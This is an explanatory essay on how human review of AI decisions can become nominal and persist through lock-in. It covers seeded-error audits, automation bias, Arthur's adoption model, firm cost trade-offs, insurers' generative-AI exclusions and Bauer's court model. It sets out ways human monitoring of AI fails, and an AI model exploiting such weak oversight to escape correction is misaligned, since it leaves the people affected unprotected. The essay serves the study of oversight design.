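# Could AI deployment lock into human oversight that exists only on paper?

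## What nominal oversight and lock-in mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks what the system produces or does, and can correct or stop it. Banks, hospitals, insurers and software companies use such arrangements, and some laws require them. They are commonly called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before a machine's decision takes effect. Psychologists and engineers have long studied why this person may check very little. Economists have separately studied why an arrangement can outlast the reasons for it, a problem they call lock-in.

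Polish job centres used an arrangement of this kind between 2014 and 2019. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer and entered answers from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Each answer was scored from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, and an algorithm used the scores to assign the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. A clerk was present throughout, but the rules made a profile hard to change.

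Such a case raises three separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The first is whether the clerks' oversight was nominal, which depends on what they could do and what they did. The second is whether the arrangement persists and, if so, what holds it in place. The Polish system lasted about five years and ended after a human rights intervention, so it was not locked in for long, however little the clerks could change. The third is whether the arrangement was worse than an alternative the job centres could actually have had, such as clerks who decided for themselves, or an algorithm with no clerk and a good appeals process. An arrangement may last because it works, and a bad one may last because no available alternative is worth the trouble of adopting.

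### Testing for nominal oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible for checking a system but does not check it or cannot change the result. It is effective when the person has the time, information, skill and authority to find and correct errors, and does so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm rarer and less severe. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call the nominal kind "fictional human oversight" and want organisations to test a reviewer's actual power instead of counting completed reviews.

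Most of these conditions produce signs that an auditor can measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, pairs each condition with an indicator. Several of its indicators match those of Kasneci and Kasneci. The most useful is the seeded test case, a known error that an auditor places among ordinary cases to see whether the reviewer catches it.

| What the reviewer needs | What an auditor can measure |
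|---|---|
| Time | Typical time per review, against the time a competent reviewer needs |
| Information | Whether the reviewer can open the original evidence behind the machine's output |
| Skill | Share of seeded errors the reviewer catches when working without the machine |
| Authority | Whether overrides changed the outcome; how long it takes to halt the system in a drill |
| Habit of checking | Share of seeded errors caught over time; override rate against the machine's known error rate |

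The approval rate is the easiest number to collect, but on its own it doesn't show whether anyone is checking the machine's work. Suppose a machine gets 10 cases in 1,000 wrong. A perfect reviewer approves 990 cases, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by one percentage point, or by a tenth of a point if the machine errs only once in 1,000 cases. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a record of outputs approved unchanged may reflect either a good model or a ceremonial review.

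*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a stricter rule, that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. The rule works only over enough cases. If the machine errs 1 per cent of the time, ten approvals in a row mean little, because there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten outputs were right. After 500 approvals in a row, the chance that the machine made no mistakes is below 1 per cent, so the operator has almost certainly approved at least one error.

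Overrides can also mislead, because a reviewer can meet a quota of corrections by rejecting good outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore does not treat a high correction rate as proof of good oversight, and calls for examining the reasons behind rejections and reading individual cases closely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine. Deliberately planting errors avoids much of the difficulty because the auditor already knows the right answer. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing 20 planted ones in a row. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may learn to recognize them.

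What a person can change also depends on when in the process they are consulted. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models this with an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A query counts as real only if the person's answer affects which outputs remain possible. The paper sorts arrangements by how many real queries the machine makes.

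Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of human oversight by how many real questions the person answers, using a route planner as an example. In trivial monitoring, the person answers none and can only let the machine run or stop it, as when the planner presents one route for the driver to accept or reject. In an endpoint action, the person answers one question at the end, and the answer becomes the output, as when the driver picks from several routes. In an involved interaction, the person answers more than one question, with no limit fixed in advance. For example, the driver may work out the journey with the planner, from when to leave to how many stops to make.

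The paper favours involved interaction because each real question gives the person some influence and some insight into what the machine is doing. It acknowledges that the more the person's and the machine's contributions mix, the harder it becomes to say afterwards who caused a bad result. It also acknowledges that the formal classes ignore human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a route are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ routes, but no driver could use a list of over a million routes.

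These classes describe what a person could change, so they set an upper limit on oversight but don't show how much actually happens. A reviewer who always picks the machine's top suggestion has reduced an endpoint action to nearly trivial monitoring, even though the software hasn't changed. Conversely, a person with only a stop button may provide effective oversight if they are paying attention and stopping is enough to prevent the harm. An involved interaction can also provide little real oversight, because, as Chiodo and colleagues note, many small exchanges may do little to alter the output.

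### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The bias was known in aviation before anyone applied the idea to AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

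*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports on an experiment in which forty clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI help. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. This figure does not show how often the clinicians made errors, or whether they did worse with the AI than without it.

Showing reviewers the machine's reasons can increase over-reliance, according to the studies that *Trusting the Tool* reviews; explanations help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the machine's does reduce over-reliance, but it means they do most of the work that the machine was supposed to save. An organisation that bought the machine for its speed will notice the delay immediately, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes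 that case-by-case review degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

Attention also declines over a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This differs from automation bias, because even a guard who distrusts the alarm system may miss an intruder in the sixth hour of a quiet night. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends seeded faults partly because they give people something to find, which keeps reviewers in practice at checking.

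Together these effects suggest that a better machine may produce a worse reviewer. Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. Each satisfactory use adds to reliance, and serious failures are too rare to correct it. They present this as a concept and have not measured it. Even where a better machine does make the reviewer worse, more errors need not get through overall. Suppose an old machine errs in 10 per cent of cases and its reviewer catches half the errors, so that 5 per cent of cases still end in error. If a new machine errs in 1 per cent of cases, that figure falls to 1 per cent even when the reviewer catches nothing. The public is then safer despite the nominal oversight, though it may be paying for a reviewer who adds nothing.

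When something goes wrong, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, because the blame falls on a human operator who had limited control over it.

Her main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. The accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks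 after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it "primarily on human error".

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to the control they had. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The operators in both cases played an active part, so a moral crumple zone does not require nominal oversight. But the term closely fits a reviewer who signs every output but cannot change any, and a firm may have its own reasons to keep such a reviewer.

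### How an arrangement locks in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert writes in an encyclopaedia article that choices people make because of temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change. This can lead to lock-in, where an arrangement persists because no party gains by leaving it on its own, even if they would all be better off switching to another arrangement together.

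In writing on the long-term future, "lock-in" also has another meaning, usually that a regime or a set of values stays fixed for centuries or longer, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. Lock-in in the economists' sense lasts years or decades, and a change in technology or law can end it. Nominal oversight is a candidate for lock-in only in the economists' sense.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, identified three conditions that helped the standard typewriter keyboard persist. The parts of the system were interrelated, since a machine was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout. Returns increased with adoption, because each office that bought the layout gave typists more reason to learn it, and each typist who learned it gave offices more reason to buy it. Finally, the investment was hard to reverse because trained typists found it hard to change their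 habits, even though manufacturers could change their machines cheaply.

The conditions make an arrangement persist in different ways. Old equipment can stay in use just because someone has already paid for it, but this persistence ends when the equipment wears out, and Puffert considers it trivial. Interrelated parts make the arrangement last longer, because each replacement has to fit the parts that remain. Increasing returns then put anyone who switches at a disadvantage unless the others switch too.

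The same conditions could exist around a human reviewer. A hospital's software might have a field for a doctor's signature, its insurer might set premiums on the assumption that a doctor signs, and a court might compare the hospital with other hospitals where doctors sign. A hospital that dropped the signature would have to deal with all three at once. The conditions only indicate what to look for, and it would take evidence to show whether real arrangements look like this.

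W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a mathematical model. He worked it out in a 1983 paper and published the best-known version in 1989; Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, puts its citations at over 13,000. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Half of the adopters, type R, lean towards A, and the other half, type S, lean towards B. They arrive in random order, each chooses once, and each option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. These are the payoffs in the version that Puffert gives, with every second column left out:

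| Previous adoptions of the option | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type R, choosing A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Type R, choosing B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Type S, choosing A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Type S, choosing B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

At the start everyone follows their own taste. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* have adopted B, a newcomer of type S gets 8 + 0.1*a* from A and 10 + 0.1*b* from B. With 80 adopters of A and 60 of B, both options give 16 and the newcomer is indifferent. Once *a* − *b* exceeds 20, type S chooses A against their own taste. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model, derives this condition for any set of payoffs. From then on both types choose A, each choice adds to its lead, and B never gets another adopter. Likewise, if B gets more than 20 ahead, everyone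 chooses B from then on.

Before that point, the lead moves up or down at random, as if a fair coin toss decided each adoption. From an even start, each technology has the same chance of winning. If A gets ten adoptions ahead by chance, its chance of winning rises to about three in four, although nothing about A has improved. With these numbers, and if payoffs keep rising at the same rate, lock-in takes a little over 400 adoptions on average. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one.

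Arthur (1983) argues in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that a small subsidy for one of two competing technologies can affect which one prevails while the outcome is still open. Once the market has locked in to the other technology, the gap between their payoffs widens with every adoption. A small subsidy then has no effect, and one large enough to work may shift the whole market to the subsidized technology.

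So far neither outcome is worse than the other, since each pleases half of the adopters. In Arthur's second table all adopters have the same preferences, and B improves faster than A:

| Previous adoptions of the option | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because it returns 10 and B returns 4. Each later adopter also chooses A, because its return has risen slightly while B's is still 4. But B would have matched A after 30 adoptions and returned more after that. If each column of the full table applies to ten adopters in turn, a hundred people who choose A receive 1,450 in total, while a hundred who chose B would have received 1,750. After a hundred people have chosen A, a newcomer gets about 20 from A and still only 4 from B, so nobody has a reason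 to switch alone.

For oversight, A could be a human signature on every output, and B a system of audits that benefits a firm only after insurers and courts have learned to rely on it. The first firm to try B would bear the cost of teaching them.

The model makes simplifying assumptions, including that adopters cannot wait because their old equipment has worn out, and that nobody owns A or B or sets a price for them. Arthur thought that lock-in most often happens differently in practice. People adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. This may be the closest match to human review of AI. A reviewer who was useful when the machine made many mistakes could remain after its mistakes have become too rare or too subtle for a person to catch.

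### The dispute over remediable errors

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that people were using "path dependence" for three different claims. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects, which may be harmless. Second-degree means that the choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. Third-degree means that a better outcome was feasible, then or now, and that the knowledge to recognise it existed, but people still failed to reach it. Only the third claim describes a remediable inefficiency, one that people could have avoided or corrected at a cost below the gain. Liebowitz and Margolis complained that people repeatedly used evidence for the weaker claims to support the strongest.

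Liebowitz and Margolis then asked when Arthur's adopters would end up with A. If nobody knows that B will improve, choosing A is an honest mistake. If everybody knows, and each person's payoff depends on how many people eventually join, they can all see that B is better for a large group and choose it. If payoffs depend only on earlier adoptions, everybody would prefer to wait, and neither technology can start unless early adopters are rewarded. A technology's owner can reward them by selling below cost at first and recovering the loss later. The owner of B can afford to offer more than the owner of A, because B will create more wealth in the end. So a remediable error requires somebody who knows that B is better and still fails to profit from it, which Liebowitz and Margolis found unlikely. They also counted the expense of coordinating people as a real cost, so if moving everyone to B costs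 more than it gains, staying with A is efficient.

Arthur had partly anticipated the point about waiting, since the adopters in his model must replace equipment that has failed. David (2000) replied more fully in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*. He objected that the third category is almost empty by definition. If everyone knew of a change that would leave them better off even after all its costs, they would be unlikely to stay where they were for long. He and Arthur had instead used "lock-in" to mean a stable state that a system cannot leave without an outside shock. His example is microwave transmission, which from the 1950s undermined the rules governing the American telephone industry and helped bring about the break-up of AT&T.

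David also argued that escaping a bad arrangement may cost far more than never entering it, so showing that escape is too expensive today does not show that nothing was lost. He added that a government may be able to solve a problem that private bargaining cannot, although its remedy may cost more than it is worth. Puffert accepts that foresight and coordination belong in the theory, but replies that foresight was usually poor in the cases economists actually study, and that it matters who wins and who loses even when the total benefit is no smaller.

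The two sides disagree less about how lock-in works than about when to call the result a failure. Anyone who says that nominal oversight is locked in and harmful should be able to do what the critics ask, which is to name a better arrangement, estimate the cost of reaching it, and explain why nobody has made money by providing it. But the critics' favourite remedy, in which the owner of a better technology subsidises its first adopters, looks weaker for oversight than for video recorders. A company that owns a better auditing tool can sell it cheaply to its first customers, but it can't control whether courts and regulators will accept the tool in place of a signature, and much of the tool's value may depend on that.

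Nominal oversight can also persist for a simpler reason, which neither of Arthur's tables includes. The people harmed by a missed error, such as patients or insurance claimants, often have no say in how the review works. If a nominal reviewer suits the firm and the harm falls on those people, the firm has no reason to change, even if every other firm would change with it. This is not lock-in, and helping firms coordinate would not end it. Ending it would require changing what the firm itself stands to gain or lose.

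## Why a firm might keep a reviewer who does not review

A firm that uses AI to make decisions can let them take effect with no human involved, have a person sign them without checking them, or pay a person to check them properly. Comparing the costs shows when signing without checking is the cheapest option, and a firm can end up with this arrangement even if no one intended a sham.

The comparison uses six quantities:

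- *p*, the share of cases the machine gets wrong
- *d*, the share of those errors that a real check finds
- *L*, the loss the firm bears for each error that gets through
- *s*, the cost of a signature
- *c*, the extra cost of a real check, on top of the signature
- *B*, the legal or regulatory cost, per case, of having no human

| Option | Cost to the firm per case |
|---|---|
| No human | *B* + *pL* |
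| Nominal reviewer | *s* + *pL* |
| Real reviewer | *s* + *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* |

A nominal reviewer catches no errors, so the expected loss is the same as with no human, and the signature is worth buying whenever *s* is below *B*. A real reviewer reduces the expected loss by *pdL*, so the firm saves money by skipping the check whenever *c* is above *pdL*. When both conditions hold, the nominal reviewer is the cheapest option. The machine's error rate appears only in the second condition, so a better machine gives the firm a reason to stop checking but doesn't affect whether the signature is worth buying.

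In this example with invented figures, an error does $10,000 of harm. A real check costs $4 per case and finds 80 per cent of errors, a signature without a check costs $0.50, and having no human reviewer costs $2.

| Situation | No human | Nominal reviewer | Real reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% errors, firm bears the whole loss | $102.00 | $100.50 | $24.50 |
| 0.01% errors, firm bears the whole loss | $3.00 | $1.50 | $4.70 |
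| 1% errors, firm bears 2% of the loss | $4.00 | $2.50 | $4.90 |

A $4 check saves the firm $80 on average when the error rate is 1 per cent, but only $0.80 when it is 0.01 per cent. The check breaks even at one error in 2,000 cases. In the bottom row, the check would prevent $80 of harm, but the firm skips it because only $1.60 of that benefit would go to the firm and the rest would go to other people.

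The firm does best with a nominal reviewer in both of the lower rows, but the remedies differ. With the very reliable machine, the firm is right to skip the check, but it wastes 50 cents on a signature to avoid *B*. Changing the rule behind *B* would end that waste. In the bottom row, removing *B* would only replace a nominal reviewer with no reviewer. The firm will start checking only if it has to bear more of the loss.

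Negligence law is supposed to make it do so. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts from the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. The firm in the bottom row is negligent by that test, because it saved $4 and caused $80 of avoidable harm. Htin doubts that courts can apply the formula this neatly to AI. A hospital may buy a tool because it finds patterns in scans that no doctor can see, and a doctor could not verify that tool's output with any amount of effort. Without a usable figure for the cost of the precaution, courts may infer fault from the accident itself.

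The signature may change what the firm pays after an error. It lowers *L* if the reviewer takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, but it could raise *L* if a court learns that the reviewer approved each case in two seconds.

### Paying for attention that nobody can see

The comparison so far assumes that a firm that pays for a real check gets one. Usually the firm can't tell whether it did, because a good machine's work is mostly correct whether or not anyone checks it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed in 2025 that paying for accuracy in this situation becomes more expensive as the machine improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

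*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and extends the problem. In its model, a reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort makes the reviewer more likely to correct the machine's errors. The firm sees whether the final output is right, but not how much effort the reviewer made.

With the illustrative figures, suppose the firm can't see whether the reviewer checks, so it pays a fixed sum for each correct output. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time, and one who checks is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Checking costs the reviewer $4 of effort and raises the chance of payment by 0.8 percentage points, so the payment must be at least $500 to make checking worthwhile. The firm would pay this on nearly every case to prevent $80 of loss, so a check that is well worth its $4 becomes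 unaffordable. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, the payment must be at least $50,000.

A bonus paid only for caught errors does better. A reviewer who checks has a *pd* chance of earning it on each case, so the bonus must be at least *c*/(*pd*), which is again $500 at an error rate of 1 per cent and $50,000 at 0.01 per cent. The firm now pays an average of $4 per case, because it rarely pays the bonus. But at the lower error rate the reviewer would wait an average of 12,500 cases for each bonus, and few people would work on those terms. The bonus would also be five times the loss that the catch prevents, which would tempt reviewers to invent errors.

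Yin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If pay is proportional to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate rules that depend only on accuracy and reward more of it still require payments that grow without limit as *p* falls, though the proven minimum rises more slowly. Their model does not allow negative payments, such as fines. A fine of $500 for each missed error would also make checking worthwhile at an error rate of 1 per cent, and would cost a diligent reviewer only $1 per case on average. At 0.01 per cent, the fine would have to be $50,000, more than most employees could pay.

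The proposed solution is the seeded test case, or sentinel task. The firm makes the machine give a wrong answer in a random share of cases and pays a bonus when the reviewer corrects it. The reviewer's reward then depends on how often the firm plants errors, not on how often the machine makes them. With planted errors in 5 per cent of cases, the bonus in the illustration falls to $100, whether the machine errs once in a hundred cases or once in ten thousand. To plant errors, the firm can alter the machine's outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors that look artificial. It can also reuse mistakes that people have already corrected. These look natural, but a firm with a very good machine will have few of them.

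Seeded cases let a firm keep reviewers attentive at a finite cost, but that cost can exceed the loss the firm avoids. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, the firm would still pay $4 a case to prevent $0.80 of loss. A firm in that position, or one that bears only 2 per cent of the harm, has no reason to plant errors unless someone requires it to.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, lists three things a firm may rationally do in response to the paradox. It may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Economists had already derived the third option, including Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. The list does not include the nominal reviewer, but a firm that has decided to rely on the AI alone and finds that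 *s* is below *B* will also have someone sign off without reviewing.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They were not deferring blindly, though, because they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from this division of cases, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. Dividing cases this way is a plausible alternative to a nominal reviewer on every case, at least where the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors. But it would be expensive for a firm that faces *B* on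 every case without a human.

### What could turn a cheap choice into lock-in

Lock-in requires that firms' past choices change the costs they face now. Nothing described so far meets that condition. If *B* disappeared tomorrow, every firm with a nominal reviewer could drop the role, whatever other firms did. Past choices could change current costs in at least six ways.

Custom is the most direct reason. Courts often judge a firm's conduct by what others in its trade do, so a firm without a human reviewer is easier to sue if all its competitors have one. Suppose *B*, the benefit per case of having a reviewer, is $2 multiplied by the share of other firms that have one, and a signature still costs $0.50. If every other firm has a reviewer, dropping the role loses $2 to save $0.50, so nobody drops it. If no other firm has one, *B* is zero and nobody adds one. The tipping point is when 25 per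 cent of other firms have a reviewer. Both outcomes are stable for the same machine and the same law, and early choices decide between them, much as in Arthur's model. If the machine is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile, firms stuck with reviewers waste $0.50 on every case.

Custom can entrench either nominal or real review, depending on what courts ask about. Htin proposes that following a widely recognised standard should count as initial evidence of reasonable care, and points to a Texas law that already protects AI developers who follow recognised risk frameworks. A standard that required only a person's approval of the output would protect nominal review. Htin wants courts to look beyond approval and treat a "warm body" without influence over the result as a failure of care.

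Insurance terms could work in a similar way if insurers charge less to firms that have a reviewer and base their prices on what most clients do. Rules that require a human could too. A rule sets *B* directly, and it becomes part of a feedback loop when lawmakers copy an arrangement because firms already use it, or when firms that have paid to comply defend the rule against cheaper rivals. Htin complains that such laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything.

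Software also makes the reviewer harder to remove. If a claims system releases no payment until someone presses "approve", a firm that would rather audit a sample afterwards needs different software, and must change the permissions, records and training built around the button. This effect is probably weaker than the legal feedbacks, because a vendor can redesign the system once and sell the change to all its customers.

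Those four feedbacks mostly make it expensive to remove the reviewer, while lost skill makes it expensive to go back to real review. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. This loss of skill lowers *d* in the cost comparison. If *d* fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the error rate at which a $4 check pays for itself would rise from 0.05 to 0.2 per cent. A firm that stopped checking because it cost slightly more than it saved could find a few years later that the gap had become much larger.

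*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for this. A reviewer engages fully with a share *h* of cases and leaves the rest to the machine. Skill grows when an engaged reviewer meets a machine failure, at a rate φ times the failure rate π, and decays at a rate γ on the cases left to the machine. Skill holds steady only if φπ*h* is at least γ(1 − *h*), so the smallest sufficient share is γ/(φπ + γ). If φπ equals γ, the reviewer must stay engaged in half the cases. If the machine's failure rate then falls to a tenth, the share rises to 91 per cent. The rise is smaller if people also learn by checking correct outputs, but it disappears only if they learn as much from those as from failures. The formula models learning and does not measure how fast any particular profession forgets.

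Firms may also stop training people in a skill before it is obsolete. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this anticipatory disinvestment. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, both have less reason to invest in people's ability to do it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

Finally, some people's jobs depend on the role. This gives reviewers, their managers and their professional bodies a reason to defend the signature requirement, and they may sincerely believe in it. But those jobs can continue even if the reviewers check nothing.

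### Insurers exclude generative AI

Insurance is the feedback that changed most in 2026. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan write on a blog of the law firm Slaughter and May that some underwriters have begun to ask firms for evidence of human-in-the-loop protocols, and expect the answers to affect premiums. These requests reward a firm for having a protocol, whether or not its reviewers catch anything. But the practice is not yet settled. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* calls the use of AI governance in underwriting "directional rather than formalized".

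Meanwhile, many insurers have prepared to stop covering AI losses altogether. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered these losses because nothing in them mentioned AI, which lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. One narrower clause excludes only advertising injury, and another excludes only harm from products and completed work.

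Insurers worry that AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted vision system on a production line passes an entire defective batch. The insurer then faces many identical claims, with little past data to price them.

Filings have grown quickly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were in force. Large insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use exclusions by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). But a filing allows an insurer to use a clause and does not show how many customers have it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk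 Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes an insurance lawyer who expects the extent of use to stay unclear until policies come up for renewal.

When insurers excluded cyberattacks from general policies, firms could already buy separate cyber insurance. The August article by Rosanes finds no equivalent for AI among "admitted" products, those sold by state-licensed insurers. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a market survey by the law firm Fenwick, reports that some insurers offer explicit AI cover but few firms have it yet. The survey also found "absolute" AI exclusions in policies that protect directors and employers.

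For the three-way comparison, an exclusion mainly raises *L*. A firm that bore 2 per cent of each loss because its insurer paid the rest would now bear all of it, and in the illustration the value of a real check would rise from $1.60 to $80. The signature also becomes less useful, since a person's approval would not obviously restore the cover. The broadest clause applies to any claim arising out of generative AI, even if AI did only a small part of the work. Both effects should give firms less reason to choose nominal review. Small firms are an exception, because they may go bankrupt before they pay a large claim and their *L* can't exceed what they own.

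### Bauer's model of courts and pledges

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, by Andreas Bauer, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the same exclusions. It considers firms that sell expert work done partly by AI and tell clients that skilled people are there to catch the AI's mistakes. Clients can't check this, so a firm can try to convince them by pledging to pay a multiple of their loss if the work fails. A firm with real reviewers would seldom have to pay, so it can make a pledge large enough that a firm with nominal reviewers wouldn't match it. The pledge has to exceed the loss because clients can't prove every failure. If they can prove half, it must be at least twice the loss to compensate them on average.

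Courts may refuse to enforce a pledge that looks like a penalty. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, courts in England ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the recipient. Bauer supposes that keeping skilled humans available could count as such an interest, but that a court will recognise it only where pledges are large enough to separate real reviewers from nominal ones. Under that assumption, whether courts enforce pledges depends on whether the market expects them to.

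If firms and clients expect courts to enforce *m* times the loss, they will next expect 1 + λ*F*(*m*) times the loss. *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a pledge of *m* times the loss is large enough, and λ is the multiple of the loss that courts allow above plain compensation. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England, so a recognised pledge is worth four times the loss. If people expect 2.5, Bauer's figures imply that the pledge is large enough in about 77 per cent of cases. The average enforced multiple is then about 3.3, so expectations rise. Expectations fall if people expect 1.5, because the pledge is large enough in only 1 per cent of cases and the average is 1.03.

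The model therefore has two stable outcomes for England. In the permissive equilibrium, courts enforce pledges to pay four times the loss, and firms with real reviewers can prove it by making such a pledge. In the compensation equilibrium, courts enforce payment of only the loss, firms can't use a pledge to prove that their reviewers are real, and no client pays extra for real oversight. The threshold between the two outcomes is 1.77 times the loss.

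Insurance matters because a pledge is worth no more than the firm can pay. If a withdrawal of cover cuts what firms can pay from 5 times the value of a job to 1.5 times, pledges stop distinguishing one firm from another and courts see no interest to protect. In Bauer's simulation, the expected multiple then falls below the watershed in the third period, and restoring the insurance after that does not bring back the permissive equilibrium. The damage is temporary if the cover returns after one period, or if firms' capacity to pay never falls below 1.77 times the value of a job.

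This is lock-in in the economists' sense, and Bauer has had a computer check the core of the logic. The premises are much less secure. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human capability as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it would remove the permissive equilibrium in the country where the court sits. The value of λ for England comes from one chain of rulings about a loan's default interest rate. The range of cases comes from an earlier paper by Bauer, and no one has measured how often clients can prove an AI failure. When random shocks are added, the expected recovery time ranges from hundreds of periods to longer than anyone could wait, depending on their volatility, which Bauer has not estimated. An authoritative ruling or a new model contract could also restore the permissive equilibrium at once.

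Two further points limit what the model shows about 2026. The exclusions it treats as the shock are standard forms for American policies, but American courts don't apply the English test. In the model, the United States has only the compensation equilibrium, so the exclusions can't set off a trap there. The model's traps are in England, India and negotiated contracts between German businesses, and insurers would have to withdraw cover there in a similar way to set them off. Firms can also escape the penalty rule by writing the payment as a price adjustment, so, as Bauer shows, the trap can cost them no more than drafting such a contract.

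Bauer founded and runs Aegis Compliance and Strategies, a compliance advisory firm, and discloses this in the paper. Such a firm could gain if its clients started worrying about proving that their oversight is real.

### Whether competition removes the reviewer

A rival prediction is that nominal oversight won't last, because competition will remove the human altogether. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden seizure of power by AI, as machines outcompete them in one role after another. They add that firms that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage to firms that hand substantial control to AI, and might not survive.

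In the cost comparison, this argument is convincing when applied to real review. In the bottom row of the illustration, a firm that checks properly spends $4.90 a case against a competitor's $2.50, and customers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper firm. But the competitor's advantage comes from having a nominal reviewer. As long as *s* stays below *B* for every firm in the market, removing the signature would raise a firm's costs, so competition would eliminate the checking but not the signature.

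A firm would remove the human only if *s* rose above *B*, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect *s* to rise and *B* to fall. AI can work at a speed and scale that people can't follow, so waiting for a signature may come to cost far more than the signer's wages. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which could lower *B*. Nominal oversight might then be a stage on the way to no oversight. How long it lasts would depend on how strongly custom, insurance and law support *B*, which Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate. Their argument is mainly a forecast based on incentives, with little direct evidence of what firms do.

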